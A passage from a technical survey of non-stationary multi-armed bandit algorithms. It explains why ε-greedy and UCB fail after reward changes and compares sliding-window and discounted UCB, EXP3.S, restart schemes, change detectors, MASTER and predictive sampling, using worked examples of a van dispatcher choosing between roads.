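In their example, an agent chooses between two arms for 2,002 rounds. Arm 1 always pays 0.5, while arm 2 pays 0 at first and 1 after the change. The agent tries each arm once, then plays 1,000 rounds before the change and 1,000 after it. With ε = 0.1, it explores arm 2 about once every 20 rounds, so it collects about 51 zeros from that arm before the change. Arm 2's average passes 0.5 only when the agent has more ones than zeros from it. At that rate, collecting 51 ones takes about 1,020 rounds, slightly more than the 1,000 that remain.

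Raising ε doesn't shorten the delay much. The agent gathers ones faster after the change, but it has also gathered more zeros before it.

| ε | Zeros from arm 2 by the change | Ones per 100 rounds afterwards | Rounds needed to match the zeros | Cost of exploring before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11 | 1 | 1,100 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 5 | 1,020 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 251 | 25 | 1,004 | 125 |

At any constant exploration rate, the agent needs about as many rounds to reverse its ranking of the arms as it had played before the change. With ε = 0.1 it loses about 470 on average, while the proven lower bound is about 275. The bound is lower because it includes the loss from exploiting the wrong arm only in runs where the agent hasn't switched by the end, which make up at least half of all runs.

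For other rewards, the number of new results needed for each old one is

(a − b) / (b′ − a),

where a is the mean of the arm that the agent prefers, and b and b′ are the old and new means of the arm that has improved. When road B rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and A stays at 0.6, the ratio is 1, as in the example above. If B rose only to 0.65, the dispatcher would need four new results for every old one.

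An ε that falls over time makes the delay much longer. In the same example, an agent with the 10/t schedule has recorded about 29 zeros from arm 2 after 1,000 rounds, and the expected number of ones it collects does not reach 29 until about round 300,000.

UCB is harder to defeat, because its bonus is larger for arms with few results. Mendelson and Tadmor overcome this by giving every arm the same long record. Every arm gives a reward of 0 until the agent has played each one c times. One arm then starts giving 1, and the others start giving a small reward Δ. The arms' scores are equal at this point, so the agent chooses among them at random. If it picks an arm that gives Δ, that arm's average rises above 0 while the others stay at 0. With suitable values of c and Δ, each further play raises the average enough to make up for the shrinking bonus, so the agent never tries the arm that gives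 1.

With two arms and a million rounds, c = 10,000 and Δ = 0.053 are enough. This uses the original UCB1 bonus, √(2 ln T / N), except that T is the length of the run instead of the current round. After 20,000 rounds of zeros, each arm has a bonus of about 0.0526. In half of all runs, the agent then picks the worse arm and stays with it for the remaining 980,000 rounds, losing 0.947 per round. The average loss over all runs is about 464,000.

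Mendelson and Tadmor prove that, with K arms and T rounds, the worst-case loss exceeds 0.3(1 − 1/K)T whenever T is greater than 32K ln T. This condition holds from about 400 rounds with two arms and from about 2,500 with ten. The same bound applies to the version of UCB whose bonus grows with ln t. In the example with two arms, that version wouldn't return to the better arm until about round 4.7 million, and a single play would then put that arm ahead.

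A loss proportional to T is much worse than the √T that Garivier and Moulines showed to be unavoidable, so the environment can't be its only cause. EXP3.S, an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards, guarantees regret of order √(KT ln(KT)) on every problem with K arms, T rounds and at most one breakpoint. With two arms and a million rounds, its regret is at most about 20,000.

### No new data, or too much old data

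These examples combine two separate faults: having no recent results from the improved arm, and letting older results outvote recent ones.

After it commits, explore-then-commit has only the first fault, since it collects nothing from the other arms. *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, by Wei, Hong and Lu, shows how much of the difficulty comes from missing data by comparing bandit agents, which see only the reward of the arm they play, with agents that see every arm's reward in every round. If the number of changes and the total variance of the rewards stay below fixed limits, an agent that sees every reward can keep its regret constant however long the run lasts. Under the same limits, a bandit agent's worst-case regret still grows with the number of rounds, T, even if the total size of the changes is also limited.

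The ε-greedy agent has the second fault. It regularly gets accurate new results from the improved arm, but gives them no more weight than results from before the change. UCB has the same fault in the three-arm simulation after arm 3 drops back to 0.4. In the example with 10,000 zeros per arm, the second fault causes the first, because the old results shrink the better arm's bonus so much that the agent stops collecting new ones.

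Failing to explore and giving old results too much weight need different remedies. Suppose a dispatcher has records of 1,000 vans on each of roads A and B when B's delivery rate rises from 0.4 to 0.8, while A's stays at 0.6. A greedy dispatcher never sends another van down B and loses an average of 0.2 deliveries per van indefinitely. A dispatcher that picks a road at random for 10% of vans (ε = 0.1) but averages its full history needs 1,000 new results from B before B's average catches up with A's. That takes about 20,000 vans and loses about 3,800 deliveries. If the dispatcher instead averages only the last 100 results from each road, B moves ahead after about 50 new results, which takes about 1,000 vans and loses about 190 deliveries.

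The shorter memory would do little for the greedy dispatcher. The dispatcher would still judge B by its last 100 results from before the change, and would try B again only if A's recent average happened to fall below 0.4. A memory of 100 results also makes both estimates noisier, which is a disadvantage when the roads aren't changing.

### Worst cases and typical cases

Each of these environments targets a particular weakness, and the losses depend heavily on when the change comes. In the ε-greedy example, the change comes halfway through the run. If it came after 100 rounds instead, an agent with ε = 0.1 would have about six zeros to outweigh, which would take about 120 rounds, and it would lose about 57 in reward. The UCB example depends on every arm giving a reward of exactly zero for thousands of rounds, followed by an unlucky tie-break. In the three-arm simulation, UCB lost very little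 from the change that favoured a rarely played arm.

The growth rates can also mislead at realistic run lengths. For the two roads, the proof guarantees a loss of only about 900 deliveries in a million, even though the loss is of order T/ln T. Upper bounds on regret can be just as uninformative. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (2024) examines MASTER, an algorithm that needs no advance information about how the environment changes. Its regret bound grows at the best possible rate, but the bound exceeds the most that any agent could lose until runs become unreasonably long.

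According to *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, real environments are rarely adversarial, and algorithms designed for adversarial rewards are too conservative for practical use. EXP3.S, one such algorithm, has a far better guarantee than UCB on problems with one breakpoint, but in the three-arm simulation it took much longer to respond to the changes than versions of UCB that discount or discard old results.

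Ordinary UCB can also do badly when rewards change smoothly rather than at a carefully timed breakpoint. In a second simulation, Garivier and Moulines kept one arm at 0.5 while the other moved smoothly between 0.1 and 0.9, so the best arm alternated. UCB again accumulated more regret than the versions that discount or discard old results. But the simulation was designed to make the best arm change repeatedly, so it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

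## How can an agent keep exploring at the right rate?

An agent in a changing environment has to keep trying the arms it has ranked low and prevent old results from outweighing new ones. Several methods do both by limiting the agent's memory. They work well if the designer knows roughly how often the environment changes, because that determines how long the memory should be. Later methods try to work without that knowledge.

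### Forgetting old results

Garivier and Moulines introduced sliding-window UCB, which applies the UCB rule to the last w rounds only. An arm's score in round t is

average reward in the window + B √(ξ ln min(t, w) / N),

where N now counts only the agent's plays of that arm in the last w rounds. If the agent hasn't played an arm in that time, the arm gets the next trial.

Suppose the dispatcher uses a window of 1,000 vans and ξ = 1/2, and the on-time rate is 0.6 on road A and 0.4 on road B. Each time an old van on B drops out of the window, N falls and B's bonus rises, until B has the higher score and gets another van. If both averages match the true rates, the scores balance when about 51 of the last 1,000 vans took B. The dispatcher therefore checks B about once every 20 vans throughout the run. Under ordinary UCB, the wait between checks would grow to about 73,000 vans by the millionth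 van.

Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, lets old results fade gradually. It multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. An arm's count and average become

N = Σ γ^(t−s)

average = Σ γ^(t−s) × (reward in round s) / N,

where both sums run over the rounds s in which the agent played that arm. The score is the average plus 2B √(ξ ln n / N), where n is the sum of N over all arms. With γ = 0.999, a result from 1,000 rounds ago counts for 0.37 of a new one.

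While an arm is idle, its discounted average stays the same because both sums shrink by the same factor. But with γ = 0.999, its count N halves every 693 rounds, and each halving raises its bonus by about 41%. The agent becomes less sure of its estimate and eventually tries the arm again.

In Garivier and Moulines' simulations, sliding-window UCB and discounted UCB performed almost equally well. Sliding-window UCB has to store the last w actions and rewards, whereas discounted UCB needs only running totals.

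### How long the memory should be

With a short window, the agent spends many rounds re-checking inferior arms. With a long one, it responds late to changes. Garivier and Moulines combine the two costs in one bound. The expected number of times the agent plays a given arm while that arm is inferior is at most

C T ln w / w + wM + (ln w)²,

where M is the number of breakpoints and C depends mainly on the gap between the arms, growing as the gap shrinks.

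The first term arises because the run contains T/w windows, and in each one the agent needs a number of trials proportional to ln w to be sure that the arm is still inferior. Ordinary UCB needs a similar logarithmic number of trials only once per run. The second term comes from the changes. For up to w rounds after a breakpoint, the window still contains results from before it, and in the worst case the agent chooses wrongly in all of those rounds.

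Ignoring C, the two main terms are equal when w = √(T ln w / M). For 100,000 rounds and four breakpoints, this gives a window of 386 rounds. The usual simplification of replacing ln w with ln T gives about 540. For rewards between 0 and 1, Garivier and Moulines recommend 2√(T ln T / M), which is about 1,070. The next table shows how much the choice of window matters for the two roads if they always differ by 0.2 and swap places four times.

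| Window | Vans sent to check the worse road | Vans misdirected after the four breakpoints, at most | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12,680 | 800 | 13,480 |
| 540 | 7,460 | 2,160 | 9,620 |
| 1,000 | 5,100 | 4,000 | 9,100 |
| 5,000 | 1,620 | 20,000 | 21,620 |

Any window between 540 and 1,000 gives a similar loss, up to about 1,900 deliveries. The best window is inversely proportional to the square root of the frequency of breakpoints, so if changes come four times as often, the window should be half as long. With a well-chosen window, regret is of order √(MT ln T). For a fixed number of breakpoints, this exceeds the unavoidable √T only by a factor of √(ln T).

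These figures apply when the number of breakpoints stays fixed as the run gets longer. If breakpoints keep arriving at a constant rate of r per round, the best window has a constant length, 2√(ln(1/r) / r), and regret grows in proportion to T. The agent then keeps losing some reward per round on average, and this loss is small only if changes are rare.

### EXP3.S

EXP3.S, the algorithm for adversarial rewards, doesn't discard results at any particular age. It gives each arm a weight and picks an arm at random, with probability

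(1 − g) × (the arm's share of the total weight) + g/K.

The agent therefore makes a fraction g of its choices without regard to past rewards. After it receives a reward x from an arm picked with probability p, it multiplies that arm's weight by e^(gx/(pK)). Dividing by p compensates for arms the agent rarely picks, because each reward from them raises their weight by a larger factor. Finally, the algorithm adds a small fraction, e/(KT), of the total weight to every arm's weight.

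This last step lets the agent recover from a change. With two roads, 100,000 rounds and four breakpoints, the recommended g is about 0.027. Without the added share, if road B had a rate of 0.4 for 50,000 rounds, road A's weight would end up about e^136 times larger than B's. If B's rate then rose to 0.8, B would need about another 50,000 rounds to catch up. This is the same belief inertia that makes ε-greedy fail. The added share keeps B's weight above roughly 1/74,000 of the total, so B needs about 4,000 rounds to catch up, however long it had been the worse road.

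The regret of EXP3.S is at most

2√(e − 1) √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)),

where S is the number of stretches between breakpoints. (Garivier and Moulines print the number of breakpoints in its place, which is one fewer.) For the example, the bound is about 9,400 deliveries. A dispatcher who always took the wrong road would lose 20,000. The bound holds for any gap between the arms and even for adversarial rewards, but the designer needs to know S to set g.

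### Restarts under a variation budget

For rewards that drift a little in every round, Besbes and colleagues divide the run into batches of equal length and have the agent restart EXP3 from scratch in each one. EXP3 is EXP3.S without the added share.

Suppose each batch has b rounds and the total variation over the whole run is V. In a batch, the agent's regret against the best fixed arm is of order √(Kb). With T/b batches, this adds up to T√(K/b). The best fixed arm may itself fall behind the best arm of the moment, but by no more than twice the variation within that batch, which adds at most 2bV over the whole run. The two amounts are equal when

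b = (T√K / 2V)^(2/3),

and their sum is then of order (KV)^(1/3) T^(2/3). If K is fixed, this is the V^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate for which the method is known. For two roads, 100,000 rounds and four jumps of 0.4, V is 1.6 and the batches should have about 1,250 rounds each.

Restarting also works with algorithms designed for fixed environments. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* considers a shop that pays customers to try products they wouldn't otherwise choose. If the shop restarts UCB1, ε-greedy or Thompson sampling in each batch, regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, with any of the three. The payments grow as T^(2/3) with UCB1, but only as T^(1/3) with ε-greedy or Thompson sampling.

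For four sudden jumps, the rate based on the number of stretches is better, since √(ST) is about 710 and V^(1/3) T^(2/3) is about 2,500 (both without constants). If the same total variation came in 1,600 steps of 0.001, √(ST) would rise to about 12,700, while the rate based on V would stay at about 2,500. The best achievable regret is on the order of the smaller rate.

### Why every fixed window has a weakness

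The guarantee of √(MT ln T) for sliding-window UCB seems to make it nearly optimal. But *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* proves that, for every window from K to T, there is an environment with at most one breakpoint in which its regret is at least

(1/20) × min(T, (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)).

EXP3.S does better in the same environments, with regret that grows only like √T, up to logarithms.

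The proof uses one environment against short windows and another against long ones. In the environment for short windows, one arm always gives a small reward and the others always give 0. An agent with a long memory would soon learn which arm is best, but the windowed agent keeps discarding what it has learned. The proof sets the gap between the rewards just small enough that the best arm has the highest score only when the agent has pulled other arms for at least 15% of the current window. The agent therefore keeps losing reward on those other arms in window after window.

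In the environment for long windows, a version of the one where ordinary UCB fails, every arm gives zero reward for many rounds before the breakpoint. If the agent picks the wrong arm just after the change, it stays with that arm until the old zeros begin to leave the window. The table gives the proven minimum losses for two arms and 100,000 rounds.

| Window | Loss when nothing changes | Loss with one breakpoint |
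|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,270 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 754 | 787 |
| 50,000 | 234 | 3,760 |

The designer has to choose a window without knowing which environment the agent will face. Even with a window of 10,000, where the two losses are nearly equal, the agent can lose more than 750. The loss with the best compromise window grows like T^(2/3).

This is consistent with Garivier and Moulines' result, because they hold the gap between the arms fixed as the run gets longer. With a fixed gap, the regret from re-checking is of order T ln w / (w × gap). For a gap of 0.2 that is modest, and a window of order √(T ln T) keeps total regret near √T. The lower bound is "gap-free", meaning that it is for the worst gap at each window and run length. The worst gap is of order √(K ln w / w), so it shrinks as the window grows. Substituting it into the same expression gives a re-checking regret of about T√(K ln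 w / w). With Garivier and Moulines' window, this is roughly T^(3/4), which is worse than T^(2/3).

So a dispatcher who knows that the roads differ by at least 0.2 can rely on the earlier guarantee. The lower bound matters if the dispatcher wants protection against gaps of any size. Even then, it is of little use for runs of ordinary length, because with two arms and the constants in the two theorems, the lower bound for sliding-window UCB exceeds the upper bound for EXP3.S only after about 10^13 rounds.

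### Forgetting only after a change

A fixed window makes the agent discard good data even when nothing has changed. An agent with a change detector keeps all its data until its results suggest a change, then discards the data and starts learning again.

One standard detector is the generalised likelihood ratio test. It splits an arm's record into the first m results, with average p₁, and the n results after them, with average p₂. If p is the average of the whole record, the evidence for a change at that point is

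m d(p₁, p) + n d(p₂, p),

where d is the function from the Lai–Robbins formula. The detector tries every possible split and raises an alarm if the largest value exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to rise roughly like ln T, because a longer run gives more opportunities for false alarms.

Suppose road B has a long record at 0.4 and then improves to 0.8. Each new van on B adds about d(0.8, 0.4) = 0.33 to the evidence, so a detector with a threshold of ln 100,000 = 11.5 raises the alarm after about 35 new vans. That takes 35 rounds if the dispatcher is already using B. But if B is the neglected road, the next van may not use it for thousands of rounds, and until then the detector gets no new data. Designers therefore often add forced exploration, in which the agent sometimes tries an arm regardless of its score.

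The best amount of forced exploration again depends on how often the environment changes. If the dispatcher forces a fraction α of vans onto the neglected road while it is still the worse one, he loses up to 0.2αT deliveries over a run of T rounds. If that road improves k times, each alarm takes about 35/α rounds, and he loses 0.2 deliveries per round until it comes. The total loss is lowest when α = √(35k/T). For two improvements in 100,000 rounds, α is about 2.6% and the total loss is about 1,060 deliveries.

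The dispatcher doesn't need to know k if forced exploration decreases while no alarm comes and is restored after each alarm. If the forced fraction is 1/√n when n rounds have passed since the last alarm, 100,000 rounds without an alarm contain about 630 forced vans, compared with 2,600 at the constant rate. But the dispatcher responds more slowly to a late change. If road B improves after 10,000 rounds without an alarm, the dispatcher needs about 3,800 more rounds to collect 35 results from it, compared with 1,300 at the constant rate. This wait grows only like √n, while a UCB agent's waits grow nearly in proportion to n. If the detector misses a change, the dispatcher keeps exploring less and less.

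Forced exploration doesn't always help. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* reports simulations with five arms and up to 100,000 rounds, averaged over 4,000 runs. Agents with a change detector had the lowest regret overall, and among these, the ones without forced exploration did better than the one with it. In one set of problems, each change moved a random selection of arms by 0.1 to 0.4. With ten evenly spaced changes, the agent with forced exploration declared 8.3 changes on average, while a UCB agent with the same kind of detector but no forced exploration declared 9.

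The result probably depends on the problems chosen. In the other set, all arms started within 0.005 of each other, so an ordinary bandit algorithm would have sampled all of them often anyway. If one arm were clearly better, such as a road with a 0.2 advantage, the agent would sample the others far less often on its own.

Detectors also miss many changes when changes are frequent or small. With 1,000 changes of 0.1 to 0.4, the same two agents declared only about 137 and 149 changes. In the set where the worst arm became the best by a margin of at most 0.05, the agent with forced exploration declared 1.2 changes out of ten. Missing a change that small adds little regret per round, though, and the agents with detectors still had the lowest regret in that set.

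The same simulations included a much simpler method, which restarts an ordinary bandit algorithm at random times. It doesn't detect changes, but its designer has to know how often they happen, because the best restart rate is proportional to the square root of the rate of change, up to logarithmic factors. If changes come every 10,000 rounds on average, the agent should restart every few hundred rounds. The agent with forced exploration and a detector had lower regret in nearly every case, although it had no information about the rate of change.

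### When the rate of change is unknown

A window, discount factor or batch length that works well when the environment changes four times can be useless when it changes 400 times. With 400 changes in 100,000 rounds, for instance, the environment changes every 250 rounds on average, so a window of 1,000 rounds always mixes results from about four different situations.

One remedy is to run several copies of an algorithm with different windows and let another bandit algorithm choose among them. Because the agent learns only from the action it takes, it has to explore more to find the best copy. Rumi, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Parameter-Free Dynamic Regret for Unconstrained Linear Bandits* that this extra exploration gives a simple version of the scheme regret of order T^(2/3).

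Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, credit Auer, Gajane and Ortner (2019) and Chen and colleagues (2019) with being the first to get close to the optimal regret in bandit problems without knowing the rate of change. An agent can do this through replay, returning at random times to options it has ruled out to check whether they have changed. Small changes take more trials to detect than large ones, so the agent needs checks of different lengths, with the long ones rare enough that they don't add much regret.

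Wei and Luo's own method, MASTER, uses such a schedule. It runs an ordinary algorithm such as UCB1 over a long block of rounds. At random times it interrupts this main run with shorter, fresh runs of the same algorithm. Each fresh run starts without data from earlier rounds, so it tries every arm again. If several runs overlap, the agent follows the shortest.

For example, MASTER divides a block of 65,536 rounds into slots of each length ℓ = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If the base algorithm's regret over n rounds is about √n, MASTER starts a fresh run of it in each slot with probability √(ℓ/65,536). The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

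| Length of run | Expected number in the block | Average time between them | Their total cost | Size of change that one can detect | Loss while waiting for one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 1,024 | 256 | 1/4 | 256 |
| 256 | 16 | 4,096 | 256 | 1/16 | 256 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 16,384 | 256 | 1/64 | 256 |

A run of 16 rounds can detect only a large change, but these runs happen often enough to limit the loss from one. A run of 4,096 rounds can detect a small change, and the agent can wait longer for such a run without losing too much. For each length, the loss from doing the runs and the loss from waiting for them are each about √65,536 = 256. There are only 17 lengths, so the total loss stays close to √T even if the agent doesn't know how often changes occur.

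MASTER restarts completely if either of two tests detects a change. The first test checks, when a fresh run ends, whether the rewards from that run were clearly higher than the agent's optimistic estimate of the best possible reward. If they were, some option must have improved. The second test checks whether the agent's rewards since the start of the block are clearly below its estimates, as they would be if the option it was using had got worse.

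Wei and Luo also apply MASTER to reinforcement learning, with policies in place of arms. They first consider learning in episodes, where the agent starts a new episode after a set number of steps, and both rewards and dynamics may change from one episode to the next. In most of the settings they cover, the regret is of the order of √(ST) or V^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is smaller, up to logarithms. This is the best possible even for an agent that knows S and V. In reinforcement learning without episodes, the agent needs to know either how much the environment changes or how long it can take to get from one state to another. Otherwise, the method adds a term of up to T^(3/4) to the regret.

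### MASTER in runs of realistic length

The constants and logarithms that the table leaves out turn out to matter a great deal. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the difference between average rewards and estimates can never exceed 1. But MASTER restarts only if the difference exceeds a threshold, and *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* shows that in practice the threshold is far above 1. For the test that looks for improvements, it is at least

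54 (log₂ T + 1) ln T / √T.

With 100,000 rounds this comes to about 35, and it doesn't fall to 1 until T reaches 1.24 billion. The test for falling rewards has a threshold one-third as high, so by the same calculation it can't restart the agent in runs shorter than about 80 million rounds. These figures assume the best case for MASTER. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a two-armed bandit, the minimum is 143 billion rounds, according to the paper.

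In the simulations with five arms, a slightly simplified version of MASTER, with a fixed block length, never detected a change in any setting. Its regret was close to that of an agent that restarted at random in 5% of rounds, and higher than that of the agents with change detectors. The regret bound has the same problem as the tests, and becomes informative only once T exceeds about 4 × 10^14.

A designer could lower the thresholds, but Wei and Luo's proof relies on the current ones to limit regret. The simulations don't show how MASTER would perform with lower thresholds. They also cover only bandits, so they don't show how well change detectors would work in reinforcement learning with many states, where a detector would have far more to monitor.

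### Counting only the changes that matter

√(ST) can also be too high, because S includes changes that leave the best arm the same, such as the drop on road C. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore count only the changes that make a different arm the best.

Even counting changes in the best arm can exaggerate the difficulty. Suppose roads A and B have rates of 0.600 and 0.601 and swap places a hundred times in 100,000 rounds. A dispatcher who stays on one road loses at most 100 deliveries, which is less than √T (about 316). Suk and Kpotufe (2022) count only "significant shifts". *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (Suk and Kim, 2025) describes these as substantial changes in the best arm. An agent that restarts only after such shifts keeps useful data that it would discard with a more sensitive detector.

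Suk and Kim extend the idea to problems with an unlimited supply of arms, such as recommending items when there are more than the system could ever try. Their agent draws a sample of arms and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. Some arms in the supply have rewards close to the maximum of 1, so the agent can measure its performance by adding up how far its rewards fall short of 1. If the total grows faster than it should in a fixed environment, the agent restarts with a new sample. The agent doesn't need to know the rate of change, and its regret is optimal up to logarithmic factors for many kinds of supply.

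In this setting, a refined version of the method has a regret bound that depends only on how much the arms' rewards fall. Increases don't make the problem harder, because the benchmark is already the highest possible reward and an improving arm can't raise it. But with two roads, an improvement on the neglected road raises the benchmark without affecting any result the dispatcher sees.

Suk and Kim point out that Garivier and Moulines' lower bound applies here too. No method can keep UCB's logarithmic regret during stable periods and also adapt well to breakpoints at unknown times. An agent that doesn't know the rate of change can still achieve regret of order √(ST), but it has to make regular checks, which add regret even if nothing ever changes.

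### Environments that respond to the agent

Most guarantees for an unknown rate of change assume that the agent's actions don't affect the changes. Suk and Kim note that the main results for a finite number of arms make this assumption, including those of Auer and colleagues, Wei and Luo, and Suk and Kpotufe. Suk and Kim's own results for an unlimited supply of arms allow the rewards to depend on the agent's earlier choices.

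Rumi and colleagues also allow this, but in a different kind of problem, where the agent chooses a vector of any size and its loss is a linear function of that vector. They run several base algorithms, each tuned for a different number of switches in the benchmark. In every round the agent picks one at random and follows it, and only that algorithm learns from the result. The regret is of order √(d(1 + S)T), up to logarithms, where d is the dimension of the vector and S is now the number of switches, which the agent doesn't need to know.

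This works because each base algorithm is guaranteed to lose almost nothing compared with choosing the zero vector, so the badly tuned ones do little harm. With N algorithms, a well-tuned one gets only one turn in N, but it can make up for this by choosing a vector N times as large. A dispatcher can't choose zero or scale up a choice, because every van has to take some road and can't take it N times over.

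Rumi and colleagues cite a proof by Marinov and Zimmert (2021) that, when the set of options is finite and the environment adapts to the agent's choices, no algorithm can achieve regret of order √((1 + S)T) without knowing S. Rival firms that move their vans in response to the dispatcher's would be such an environment, although they are less hostile than the opponent in the proof.

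## Does faster change always call for more exploration?

Methods that limit an agent's memory, such as sliding-window UCB, make it explore more when the environment changes faster. This makes sense because an arm is more likely to have changed since the agent last tried it. But what the agent learns from trying an arm also goes out of date sooner, perhaps before the agent can use it to make up for the reward it lost by exploring.

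### What a test is worth

Suppose the dispatcher considers sending a van down a little-used road. On average this test costs c on-time deliveries. With probability p, the dispatcher discovers that the road is better than the usual one by g deliveries per van. If the chance of a change in each round is h, the discovery lasts 1/h rounds on average, so the test pays if

pg/h > c.

Suppose p = 0.1, g = 0.2 and c = 0.3. If h is 0.01, a discovery lasts 100 rounds and the test is worth 2 deliveries, well above c. If h is 0.1, a discovery lasts 10 rounds and the test is worth only 0.2 deliveries, which is less than c. The test's value equals c when there is one change every 15 rounds.

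This calculation leaves out several things. One van rarely reveals a road's on-time rate, so a real test needs many vans. The dispatcher also loses deliveries before noticing that a discovery has gone out of date. Testing one road may provide information about others. Most importantly, p depends on h, because another test can't succeed if the last one showed that the road was worse and nothing has changed since.

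A slightly fuller model includes this last effect. The usual road always pays 0.6 per van, and the other road pays either 0.8 or 0.3. In each round, with probability h, the other road's value changes to a new one, which is 0.8 with probability 0.1 and 0.3 otherwise. One van is enough to see the current value. The dispatcher tries the other road n rounds after last seeing it pay 0.3, and stays on it for as long as it pays 0.8. Compared with never testing, the average gain per round is

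(gLp − c) / (n + Lp),

where p = 0.1 × (1 − (1 − h)ⁿ) is now the chance that a test succeeds and L = 1/(0.9h) is the average length of a good spell.

| Chance of a change in each round | Best wait between tests | Deliveries gained per 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 556 | 19.0 |
| 0.001 | 182 | 17.0 |
| 0.01 | 66 | 10.9 |
| 0.03 | 47 | 5.3 |
| 0.05 | 46 | 2.1 |
| 0.07 | 64 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | never test | 0 |

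As change speeds up, the dispatcher should at first test more often, until the road changes about once every 25 rounds. Beyond that point the dispatcher should test less often, and above h = 0.074 not at all. (This limit is slightly higher than in the simple rule because a good road sometimes stays good after a change.)

### A coin that changes too fast

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example where exploring is not worthwhile. An agent chooses between two coins and earns a dollar for each head. The agent knows that the first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second comes from a bag in which half the coins always land heads and half always land tails. After every round, a new coin from the bag replaces the second coin with probability 0.99.

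One toss reveals everything about the second coin, but that coin is almost certainly gone by the next round. The best strategy is to toss the first coin every time, which pays 99 cents a toss on average.

An agent using Thompson sampling earns at most 75 cents per toss on average, even though its beliefs are correct. The probability that the current second coin lands heads every time is always close to one half. When the agent draws the coin's bias from this belief, it gets 1 about half the time, and it then tosses the second coin because 1 is higher than the first coin's 0.99. About half its tosses are therefore of the first coin, which pays 99 cents on average, and the other half are of the second, which pays about 50.

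The loss can be much greater with more coins. Suppose there are many fast-changing coins, and only 1% of the coins in the bag always land heads. The agent then has about a 1% chance of drawing a bias of 1 for each fast-changing coin. With 500 such coins, at least one gets this draw in over 99% of rounds, so the agent almost never tosses the reliable coin. Liu and colleagues calculate that with enough coins the agent earns at most 2 cents a toss.

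Forgetting old results doesn't solve this problem. Liu and colleagues point out that versions of Thompson sampling with sliding windows, discounting or change detectors also keep tossing the second coin. These versions estimate the current rewards differently but still explore without accounting for how long the information will be useful. Sliding-window UCB has the same weakness. Garivier and Moulines' formula for the window length, which is meant for rare changes, gives about two tosses here. With that window, the agent tosses the second coin at least once every three rounds and earns at most about 83 cents.

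The missing consideration is what Liu and colleagues call information durability, the degree to which a reward observed now affects beliefs about later rewards. Information stays durable forever if the environment never changes, but in a changing environment its durability can differ between arms, and an agent should be more willing to explore the arms where it is high.

### Predictive sampling

Predictive sampling, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes what the agent draws at random. Each round has three steps:

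1. Given all past results, the agent draws one possible sequence of future rewards for every arm, starting with the next round.
2. It treats this sequence as true and works out what each arm should pay now.
3. It plays the arm with the highest estimate, observes the reward and updates its beliefs.

If an arm changes slowly, its future rewards are strong evidence about its present one. The estimate for that arm then varies widely with the future the agent draws, so the agent often tries it. If the arm changes quickly, the estimate stays close to the arm's average whatever future the agent draws.

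Suppose the agent samples a future in which the second coin lands heads in the next round. There is a 99% chance that the coin will be replaced before then, so the sampled result raises the probability that the current coin is a heads coin only from 0.5 to 0.505. Even if the agent also knows the previous result, its estimate stays between 0.49 and 0.51. The estimate never reaches 0.99, so the agent always tosses the first coin.

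If the chance of replacement were 0.001 instead, the same draw would raise the estimate to 0.9995, and the agent would try the second coin. In an environment that never changes, predictive sampling and Thompson sampling behave identically.

Predictive sampling still explores too much in some cases. With a replacement probability of q, drawing a head raises the estimate to 1 − q/2, so the agent tries the second coin if q is below 0.02. But testing pays in the long run only if q is below about 0.01. A run of heads lasts 2/q tosses on average and gains one cent per toss over the first coin. The agent needs two tests on average to find a run, and it loses 99 cents on the failed test and another 99 cents when the run ends. At q = 0.01, the agent gains $2.00 from the run and loses $1.98, so it barely breaks even.

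Liu and colleagues also derive predictive sampling for arms whose mean rewards drift around a long-run average. Each round, an arm's mean reward keeps a fraction γ of its distance from that average and receives a new random shock. Predictive sampling draws its estimates around the same centre as Thompson sampling, but with a smaller spread. For an untried arm whose noise has the same variance as its mean reward, the spread is about 75% of Thompson sampling's if γ = 0.9 and only 7% if γ = 0.1.

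In one of their simulations, the first arm had a long-run average of 0.65 and changed very quickly (γ = 0.1), while the second averaged 0.55 and changed slowly (γ = 0.99). Predictive sampling collected more reward than sliding-window UCB, discounted UCB and EXP3 with restarts, although it explored less than any of them. In a sample run, predictive sampling chose the slow arm more often when that arm's reward was relatively high.

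Predictive sampling was also given the parameters of the process that generated the rewards, while its rivals were given only the number of breakpoints or the variation budget. Its theoretical guarantee is weaker than the simulations suggest. In a two-coin game where the known coin lands heads 90% of the time, q must be above 0.85 for the regret bound to prove that predictive sampling beats Thompson sampling.

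Liu and colleagues describe a case in which predictive sampling doesn't account for how long information stays useful. If an arm's reward has no noise and changes only every few rounds, the next reward usually equals the current one. Predictive sampling then tries the arm about as often as Thompson sampling does, no matter how soon the reward will change.

### Learning now which arm will be best later

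Predictive sampling always plays the arm with the highest estimate, so it won't choose an arm that it knows to be inferior at the moment. Song, Russo and Pacchiano (2026), in *Future Information-Directed Sampling for Bayesian Nonstationary Bandits*, propose a method that sometimes does. In each round the agent calculates two quantities for every arm. One is the arm's expected reward now. The other is the amount of information that its next reward would give about which arms will be best in later rounds. The agent then sets its probabilities of playing each arm to maximise

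expected reward + σ √(2K × expected information),

where K is the number of arms and σ measures how widely rewards can vary around their expected values. The best solution never needs more than two arms. An older method, information-directed sampling, instead counts information about which arm is best in the current round.

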